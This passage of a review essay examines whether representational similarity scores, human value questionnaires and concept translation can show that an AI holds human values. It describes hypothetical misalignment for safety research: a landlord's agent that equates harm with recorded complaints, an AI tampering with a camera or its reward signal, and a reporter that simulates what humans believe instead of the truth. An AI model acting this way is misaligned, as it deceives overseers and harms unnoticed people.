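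*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes both of these accounts. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the trees shared, so the tree score mostly measures nearest neighbours again. The trees shared more of the remaining links than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this increased with model size.

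They also found that calibration can itself remove a real trend. The CKA of two unrelated representations averages

√(p_X · p_Y) / (n − 1)

where p is roughly the number of directions that a representation makes substantial use of. In a search across all layers, the layers with the largest p set the threshold, even if the best match is somewhere else. If that threshold grows faster with model size than the score does, the calibrated score falls. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. That family had only three sizes, so neither number means much by itself. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families they studied. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

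Small technical choices also had large effects. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before comparing models. Shi and colleagues found that, for one model family, skipping this step changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in mutual nearest neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement holds with more data. An image network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pictures and captions, but 0.8% with 15 million. Agreement stayed much higher between pairs of language models and between pairs of image networks, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on large sets.

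In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both systems choose it. In a huge collection, they can choose different but sensible matches: the image network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to this change of scale. The systems agree about broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

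The choice of score affects how serious this looks. Koepke and colleagues measured the agreement between image networks and language models on another set of pictures. It was 83% to 92% as high as the agreement between two good image networks when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% as high with RSA. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only those three, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

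Value tests usually concern fine distinctions. Most systems will distinguish repairs from recipes, but the tester needs to know whether they distinguish a repair that silently harms someone from one that doesn't.

The trend also doesn't seem to continue indefinitely. Koepke and colleagues added newer language models and found that models with better results on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more closely with an image network. The trend partly continued on the older language benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used.

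Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.612. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Networks with the same design process text in similar ways before training, and training made them less alike.

### Agreement with people

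Even if all models converged on the same concepts, those might not be human concepts. The models learn from much of the same text and have similar designs, so they could all make a distinction that no person makes, or all miss one that everyone makes.

If model A is similar to people and model B is similar to model A, B may still be less similar to people than A is. The similarity score CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities. If A scores 0.9 with people and B scores 0.9 with A, each angle is about 26 degrees. The angle between B and people could then be as large as 52 degrees, so B's score with people could be as low as 0.62.

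A tester has to measure agreement with people directly, commonly with the odd-one-out task. People see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. To get a model's answer, researchers find which two pictures the model represents most similarly and count the third as its choice. Random guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a learned linear transformation, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, made networks agree with people substantially more. The improvement carried over to pictures not used to learn the transformation and to two datasets from a different task. This suggests that the networks already had much of the information people use but gave it too little weight. In the earlier example, v would have a variance of 1 in the network's representation and 9 in people's.

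Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, retrained networks to judge more like people, using AligNet, a large set of judgements from a model they had first adjusted to agree with people. They then tested the networks on three sets of image triplets (detailed results are in the paper's 2024 preprint). On one set, two people agreed about 62% of the time, and the retrained networks agreed with people 66% to 69% of the time. The network that improved most had started at about 35%, barely better than guessing. On an easier set, people agreed with each other 89% of the time, and the retrained networks agreed with them 93% to 94% of the time.

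A network that learns the most common answer can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 75% of people choose the first of three pictures and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two people picked at random then agree 59% of the time, but a network that always chooses the first picture agrees with 75% of people. A tester among the other 25% has a different concept from the network, and the average doesn't show this.

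A high score on familiar objects may not extend to other kinds of judgement. *MAME* used people's feedback to find changes to an image that they could barely notice. The study found good agreement between people and networks on high-level features but not on low-level visual processing.

The evidence for language models is also mixed. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models' representations align with activity in brain areas that handle high-level vision. However, when Wynn and colleagues had language models rate actions, the ratings matched people's only loosely, and actions are closer than objects to what a value test covers.

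A single score also doesn't show where two systems agree. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) examine the separate dimensions behind the agreement in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. This would be more useful to a tester than an average, because one of those dimensions could be the one that matters for the test.

The odd-one-out task could reveal that the landlord's agent and the tester use different concepts. The three cases might be a gas leak that injures a tenant who complains, a cold flat that makes a silent tenant ill, and a complaint about the colour of the paint. The tester would pick the paint because the other two cases involve harm, while the agent would pick the silent tenant because the other two involve a complaint. Triplets of household objects would never reveal this difference, however many the tester used.

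### What a claim about values would need

As in a preference test, the inputs have to include cases that separate the concepts the tester wants to distinguish. Harm and complaints always coincide in the four outcomes from the landlord's original test, so the CKA between the tester's features (job done and harm) and the agent's (job done and complaint) is exactly 1. Adding the two outcomes where harm and complaints differ reduces it to 0.50.

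A random sample of real repairs might not help much. Suppose 100 repairs in 1,000 harm someone, 95 of the harmed tenants complain, and nobody else does. The CKA between harm alone and complaints alone is 0.94, although the agent is wrong about every harmed tenant who doesn't complain. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on another, so a claim of convergence has to specify the inputs.

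It would be better to use only repairs without complaints and make half of them harmful, since the agent's features don't distinguish harmful repairs from harmless ones in this group. A real network would still represent incidental details such as the wording, and some of these might happen to correlate with harm.

For that reason the score also needs a baseline. Shuffling gives one, but the tester has to choose which items can be swapped. If the test includes 20 versions of each scenario, those versions aren't independent, so Gröger and colleagues' method requires shuffles that account for those groups. A tester could also shuffle only among repairs of the same type. A score above that baseline would require some agreement about how one boiler repair differs from another, not just how boilers differ from stairs.

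Shuffling tests only whether two representations are related at all. The similarity could come from the model's design rather than from what it learned, so the tester should also compare the score with an untrained model's. A ceiling is also useful, such as the score between two groups of people.

Finally, someone has to show that the score predicts behaviour. Ding and colleagues describe a way to check this. The tester would collect many versions of an agent, measure how often each one refuses repairs that are silently harmful, and take the best as a reference. The tester would then calculate how far each version's representation is from the reference's. If the score predicts behaviour, the versions furthest from the reference should behave most differently from it.

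A high similarity score does not guarantee that concepts match. The models in *Convergence Without Understanding* had similar representations but disagreed in their reasoning, and their representations were most similar on the hard problems where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers who rely on similarity scores risk mistaking accidental correlations for shared content, and that they should study what a representation does when the system performs a task. An agent might represent harm exactly as people do but base its decisions on something else, such as the contents of a complaints file.

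Ding and colleagues ran their own check of similarity scores on four kinds of change to a network. Some scores, computed only from the networks' representations of familiar data, predicted how well the networks would do on unfamiliar data. But in one set of networks, none of the scores did better than chance.

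## Do human value questionnaires measure the same thing in a language model?

Similarity scores require a model's activations, which outside testers rarely have, but questionnaires need only its answers. Psychologists have used questionnaires for decades to compare people from different countries, so researchers can try many existing ones on models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for example, put value questions to 106 models in about 31.8 million queries, then placed the models and people in a shared space of values.

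Many of these studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human values into ten types, such as benevolence, power and hedonism. His Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) briefly describes fictional people and asks respondents to rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. A model can easily fill it in and get a score for benevolence, but it is hard to know whether that score means what it would mean for a person.

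### Latent traits and measurement invariance

Nobody can observe benevolence directly. Psychologists treat it as a latent trait, a hidden quantity that they infer from answers. In the simplest model, the answer to an item (a single question or statement) is

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading on a trait is how strongly the item depends on that trait. If several items load strongly on one trait, people who agree with one of them tend to agree with the rest. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can find such groups from the answers alone. The factor structure is the pattern of which items go with which traits.

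Measurement invariance is the property that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Formally,

P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

so if you know someone's trait level, learning which group they belong to tells you nothing more about how they will answer.

Suppose people in one country answer an item with 1 + w, where w is their trait level. In a second country, where it is polite to agree, people answer with 2 + w. In a third, where the item means something slightly different, they answer with 2 + 0.5w. Someone who answers 4 has a trait level of 3 in the first country, 2 in the second and 4 in the third.

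Researchers check invariance in steps. Configural invariance requires the same items to go with the same traits. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which the first two countries have and the third doesn't. It lets researchers compare how a trait relates to other things in each group. To compare averages, they normally want scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts. Strict invariance requires equal noise as well.

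These checks need a population of respondents, and it isn't obvious what that means for language models. Some researchers count each model as one respondent, while others have a single model play many characters.

### An early warning

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tried both. They first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some items, for instance, describe an extravert and others an introvert, and the models tended to agree with both.

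To measure this, the researchers flipped the answers to the reversed items so that a high number always meant more of the trait. They then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the other items. The difference averaged close to 0 among about a million people. A program that strongly agreed with everything would score 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and the other two models scored about 1.5.

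Each model then filled in another Big Five questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. In people's answers, the items form five clear groups, one per trait, but they did not in any of the models' answers. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire's reliability, did not reveal this problem. It measures how strongly answers to the items correlate, and it was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.87 for people, so a researcher who looked only at alpha might have concluded that the questionnaire worked better on Llama 2.

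Sühr and colleagues' results could mean that the models have no such traits, or that they have stable traits of their own that these items don't measure. Either way, nobody can interpret the scores as they would a person's.

More recent models get closer to the human structure, at least when they imitate people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real people, including their earlier survey answers, and had the models answer as those people would. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the five expected groups of items on one personality questionnaire regardless of how much information it had. But no comparison between people and their imitations reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings.

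The result can also depend on the questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that they preserved the factor structure of a questionnaire about work performance. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, their average match with the human structure was 0.859 out of 1, but random structures averaged 0.764, and ten of the models couldn't be distinguished from chance.

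### Separating a trait from a response bias

A response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of a scale whatever the question says. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) describe each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is their bias. For a forward item, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, k is 1. For a reversed item, k is −1. The trait therefore moves answers to the two sorts of item in opposite directions, whereas the bias moves them in the same direction. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R is their average answer to the reversed ones, the estimates are

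θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, m is 3. Suppose a model averages 4 on forward items such as "I worry about things" and also 4 on reversed items such as "I keep my cool". Its trait estimate is 3 + 0 = 3, which is no leaning either way, and its bias is 4 − 3 = 1. If a second model averages 4 and 2, its trait estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 and its bias is 0. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both models a 4. (Sühr and colleagues' measure is twice b, so GPT-4's 0.6 is a bias of 0.3.)

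Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they calculated the correlation ρ between respondents' forward and reversed averages. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reversed ones, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. The share of the differences due to bias is

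(1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, so the bias share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale for all five traits, which looks more like answers that ignore the content of the items than like a real personality that training gave every model. A shared personality could also let bias dominate these shares, because they describe differences between respondents and the models' traits would differ little.

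More capable models are less biased. Over a wider set of questionnaires and tasks, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Among the open models (1 to 70 billion parameters), larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend could be due to chance. The proprietary models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer models may be less biased.

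Using tasks instead of questions didn't help. Meyer and colleagues also tested risk preference, partly with choices between lotteries. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the average correlation between items was 0.61 when nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, which made the models seem consistent. The correlation fell to about zero when forward and reversed items were balanced.

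Meyer and colleagues measured personality and risk preference, so their result may not fully apply to moral values. Researchers often look at which values a respondent ranks highest, and a bias that raises every answer equally doesn't change the ranking.

Balancing the items wouldn't expose the landlord's agent either. Suppose it has learned to use "harm" to mean recorded complaints. It would strongly agree that it avoids harming tenants (5) and strongly disagree that harming them is acceptable (1), so it would get a perfect trait estimate of 5 and a bias of 0. It would fail an item about protecting tenants who fall ill and tell nobody. That item should correlate with the other harm items among people, but it wouldn't among many agents like this one. Metric invariance would therefore fail, which would warn researchers of the problem if somebody had thought to include the item.

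### One pattern behind 45 questionnaires

Answers can also reflect a trait that the questionnaire's designers never meant to measure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, empathy and well-being. They then looked for principal components, which are weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores, and the second for 12.0%.

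The researchers called this component the Pinocchio dimension because it seems partly to track how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. To check this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed less, especially on certain items, including some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave most weight to the items where disagreement shrank correlated at 0.864 with the component.

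Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, also rated the items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to fall at one end of the component and socially desirable items at the other. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, so this interpretation is partial. The properties didn't include whether an item was reverse-scored, so a general tendency to agree may explain some of the rest. The study also has no human sample for comparison, so it is hard to say how unusual 47.1% is.

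This matters for values because many items about caring for others are worded as feelings. Someone who denies feeling sorry for people in trouble is probably rather cold, but a model that denies it may only be denying that it has feelings, perhaps because its developer trained it to. It could still treat those people very well. Models from the same developer can differ greatly on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. Scores across the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, so the gap between these two covers nearly two-thirds of the range.

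### Sorting 140 statements

A model can't agree with everything if it has to rank statements against each other. In a Q-sort, respondents place statements in columns from least to most important, with a fixed number of places in each column. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with 8 places in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model ranked the statements 10 times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is.

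The researchers used factor analysis to sort the people into three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Each statement has a position in all three viewpoints, so the statements form a map in which two statements are close together if they have similar positions in each viewpoint. The researchers made a similar map for each model and compared it with the human one using representational similarity analysis (which compares distances between statements) and a Procrustes score (which compares positions after rotation).

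Agreement between models and people was weak. DeepSeek-V3 did best on distances, with a correlation of 0.176 with people, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. GPT-5.1 had the best Procrustes score, 0.372.

Models that gave consistent answers didn't necessarily have maps closer to the human one. At temperature 0, repeated rankings by Gemini-2.5-Pro had an average correlation of 0.997 with each other, but its map's correlation with the human map was −0.033. GPT-5.1's rankings had a correlation of only 0.484 with each other, but its map had a higher correlation with the human map, at 0.105.

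The study builds the human map from differences between people with different viewpoints, but it builds a model's map from differences between ten attempts by the same model, which may be little more than noise. It uses principal component analysis, which in its standard form subtracts the average first, so whatever the model ranks the same way every time drops out. A model that gave the same perfectly human ranking ten times would therefore have no map. Two of the Qwen models did give identical rankings every time, and the researchers had to leave those models' scores blank.

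They also compared each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint, a simpler method that avoids this problem. Agreement was still weak, with a median correlation of 0.143 and a maximum of 0.332.

But some of the mismatch with people may be due to the wording of the prompt. When the researchers reworded it for GPT-5.1, the model's average rankings under the two wordings had a correlation of 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at the higher temperature. The two sets of rankings matched each other about as poorly as models' rankings matched people's. If rewording the prompt can change one model's rankings that much, it is hard to interpret a poor match with people as a difference in values.

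The human evidence is also limited. The results barely changed when the researchers left out any one of the 35 people, but only five people define the third viewpoint, and a different group of 35 might have produced different viewpoints.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A tester may only need a questionnaire to predict what the model will do. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open models' questionnaire answers with their likely replies to ordinary requests.

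Song and colleagues used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums or an advice column, each with five possible replies. Earlier researchers had asked 681 people how close each reply was to their own thinking, and found which replies appeal to people with which values. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. A model that tended to give higher probability to the replies linked to benevolence got a high score for benevolence.

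Two versions of the PVQ ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the model's replies was only about 0.3. The correlation was even lower for personality traits, although a ranking of five traits is a very rough measure.

The people who rated the replies had also filled in a short PVQ, and their answers did help predict which replies they identified with (p = 0.001).

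Song and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to the wording. It is fairly obvious that a questionnaire item about having a forgiving nature measures agreeableness, but less obvious that a question about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend does. When they asked the models what each item measured, the average accuracy score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies.

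They then rewrote the items to be less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. For personality, the intended trait then explained 24% of the variation in the models' answers, down from 49%. For values, it explained 43%, down from 53%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.078). This supports the explanation for personality but leaves it uncertain for values.

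This fits Chlapanis and colleagues' finding that models can rate abstract nouns for emotion or morality when asked but rarely mention either unprompted.

When the models were told to answer as members of a group, such as older or left-wing people, they generally shifted their PVQ answers in the direction that a large European survey would predict. The probabilities of their replies also shifted, but overall those shifts did not resemble the survey results.

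The replies are an imperfect measure of behaviour. People or other models wrote them, and a model may assign a reply low probability because of its style rather than the values it expresses. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for reply length, but they didn't test what the models write freely.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

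The models' questionnaire scores didn't predict their behaviour, even though the questionnaires met one traditional standard of validity. Psychologists expect a valid test to correlate with tests of related traits, and models with higher racism scores did tend to have higher sexism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But models with better scores for sexism or racism tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, a pattern that can hurt women's chances of being hired.

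Jung and colleagues used only one task per trait, and another language model scored the moral advice, so some of the mismatch may come from the tasks. Some of it also comes from unreliable answers. When the researchers reversed the order of the options on the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer only 19% of the time.

### Questionnaires written for models

Perhaps these questionnaires fail because they ask about human traits, such as enjoying parties, and miss habits more typical of models, such as adding disclaimers to recipes. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and hedging, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models.

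The answers formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors held up well when he split the data in half or left out any one developer's models, except that verbosity weakened without OpenAI's models. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five traits, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. The average correlation between people's ratings and the judges' ratings was much higher, at 0.51, so the replies did contain something to detect.

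Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but models that described themselves as verbose didn't write noticeably longer replies.

With only 25 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation for any one trait, and 20 prompts may not bring out every trait. The format of the questions also affected the results. Contreras wrote some items as statements to agree with and others as scenarios with four options, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated even when the items targeted the same behaviour.

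For one trait, responsiveness, models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.53 with the language models' ratings but 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire using only language models might have concluded that the questionnaire worked for this trait.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models using only scenarios. In *GYROval*, they gave each model pairs of defensible actions and counted how often it chose the one that reflected a particular cultural value. A model's score could shift by more than 20% of the scale when the role or topic changed, but the order of the models stayed much the same, including between English and Russian. It is therefore reasonable to say that one model leans further in some direction than another on these scenarios, but the results don't show whether the order would hold in the models' everyday work. In STONIC,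 another project that Didenko and colleagues mention, the median correlation between models' PVQ answers and how they completed situations in their own words was 0.04.

### How strict should the standard be?

Human value surveys often fail the same checks. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes studies of the 21-item PVQ across European countries that could distinguish only seven groups of values instead of ten. These seven had metric but not scalar invariance, so differences between countries' averages may not mean much. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* advises against comparing average scores on the main questionnaire for moral values, one of the three that Jung and colleagues used. According to research cited in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), the World Values Survey lacks even configural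 and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

It would be odd to reject a questionnaire for models because it fails a standard that it also fails for people from different countries. Still, the PVQ's loadings are similar enough across countries for researchers to compare how values relate to other things. Zhang and Ma's imitations of people didn't reach that level of similarity on personality, even though they were based on real people's answers.

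*To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, argues that a measurement can be valid without invariance, because an item can reasonably work differently for men and women and still belong in the questionnaire. It also argues that invariance doesn't guarantee validity, because the check can't detect an influence that affects all the items equally. An AI that read "harm" as "recorded complaint" in every item could therefore pass.

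Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) take the opposite view in *Does strict invariance matter?* They show that comparing groups' average scores on items with a few ordered answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", requires full strict invariance. In their simulations, ignoring differences in noise could produce false positives 19.5% of the time, when researchers usually aim for 5%. Most studies of models' values compare average scores on such items, so this applies to them directly. A tester who only wants to predict behaviour needs invariance less, because a score can help predict behaviour even if nobody knows quite what it measures.

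*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review which found that people's questionnaire answers also correlate only weakly, at about 0 to 0.20, with their behaviour in tests of the same trait. Contreras's 0.09 is within that range. But people's personality scores do predict important outcomes, including divorce and success at work, and none of the studies above found anything comparable for models.

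In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers give models particular values to adopt, then check whether those values are associated with choices about charity and everyday behaviour as they are in people. But some of the measures of these choices and behaviour are also questionnaires, so a model could match the human pattern by knowing how a generous person would answer them.

Ratings of real behaviour are harder to satisfy in this way, but they depend on what the raters can see. People who rated the landlord's agent from its repair log would probably call it careful, because the log shows no complaints even though the frail tenant has no heating. The agent would describe itself the same way, so its questionnaire answers would correctly predict its rated behaviour.

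## Can an AI's concepts be translated into human ones?

The landlord's agent may represent more than it writes in the repair log. Its activations might contain information about the cold flat even though the cold doesn't affect its choices. A translation is a map from the AI's concepts to human ones that lets a tester read off what the AI represents. A good translation could let the tester learn about the frail tenant from the agent itself. But a good translation may not exist, and a bad one can look just as good on every case the tester can check.

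### Goals written for an outdated model

The problem arises for an AI's goals as well as for tests. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an AI whose programmers define its goal using a model of the world that they understand. The AI then learns a better model, which may not contain the things the goal mentions. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the AI switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it is no longer clear what the goal refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world.

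Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the AI's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the room and the AI might tamper with the signal.

The alternative is to translate the goal. De Blanc's map M gives, for each state s in the new model, the probability M(o | s) that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. The AI then scores the new state as

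new score(s) = Σ M(o | s) × old score(o)

where Σ means adding up over all the old states.

To choose M, de Blanc uses a second map from the old model back to the new one. If the AI translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

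De Blanc tried this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares (0.503 and 0.496). The AI therefore still wants to stand at the right end. If its goal had been the third of the four squares, it would now value the fourth of the five squares at 1 and the middle square at about 0.5.

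The method works here partly because the ends look different. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on how the models behave, not on the names programmers gave the states. If two states behave identically in the old model, the program can swap them without changing the mismatch. Suppose a model's only observations are complaints and finished jobs, and a tenant's silent illness never affects either. The program could then swap "silently ill" and "well", and the translation might reverse a goal of preventing silent illness.

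De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It needs two small models written out in full, and the search can settle on a map that isn't the best. Nobody has written out such a model for a large neural network, so researchers have looked for ways to train a translator instead.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a high-tech vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses a camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of.

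Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old picture, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The problem is how to get this information out of the predictor.

An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can check the answers in simple cases, so developers would train the reporter on those and hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones.

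Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and converts it into an answer. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains a diamond. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as the answer.

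In the training cases people know what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if they mislabel 10 answers out of 1,000, the direct translator matches 990 of their labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000.

A reporter for the landlord's agent would be ambiguous in the same way. If asked whether replacing the boiler will harm anyone, a direct translator would answer yes, because the agent's model includes a frail tenant in a cold flat, but a human simulator would answer no, because a tester who read the file would think everyone was fine.

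Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they propose a remedy, then try to describe a possible situation, however unlikely, where it fails. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator.

In one remedy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Unlike a direct translator, a reporter that imitates the watchers gets these cases wrong. The landlord's tester could similarly simulate repairs that harm a tenant but leave nothing in the complaints file.

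The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better-informed person. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator uses flaw 9, and the watchers miss it because they think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates someone checking all 100 flaws would still answer correctly throughout training. It would fail later, when the AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

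This might be good enough for the landlord, since people understand how a cold flat makes someone ill. The counterexample matters most for an AI whose plans depend on things people can't understand, even with help.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The two models might differ in a tidy way, as when an AI thinks about atoms and people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy differences, where people wouldn't recognize the AI's internal categories as concepts at all.

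### Natural latents

In a more hopeful theory, some concepts always have a translation. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain what they see with completely different latent variables, which are quantities they can't observe directly. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

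Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Redundancy means that she can work out Λ from either part alone, using some function f₁ or f₂. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. Alice can work it out from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing about a distant chunk from the details of this one.

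Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's concept Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent variable of Bob's that also meets the mediation condition. X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ, and Bob's variable must account for everything they have in common, so it must contain Λ too.

They also prove that no other concept has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since either meets the mediation condition. Alice's concept therefore has to be recoverable from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

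If Alice is the tester and Bob is the AI, only the tester's concept has to be natural, so the AI's concepts can be very strange. This suggests that de Blanc's temperature goal would survive the switch to a quantum model, provided the new model explains how the different parts of the gas are related.

### A coin tossed many times

Suppose a bag contains two trick coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times, then tosses it ten more times. Λ stands for which coin was drawn. Once you know the coin, the two batches of tosses are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy nearly holds, because you can almost always identify the coin from either batch alone.

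The theorem allows for such near misses and measures them in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. You start with one bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. After seeing ten tosses you have about 0.0027 bits left on average. Now suppose Bob thinks about how the coin's weight is distributed, and his description also makes the two batches independent. Alice can work out Λ from it with a remaining uncertainty of at most

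ε_mediation + 2 × ε_redundancy = 0 + 2 × 0.0027 = 0.0054 bits

where each ε is the amount by which a condition fails.

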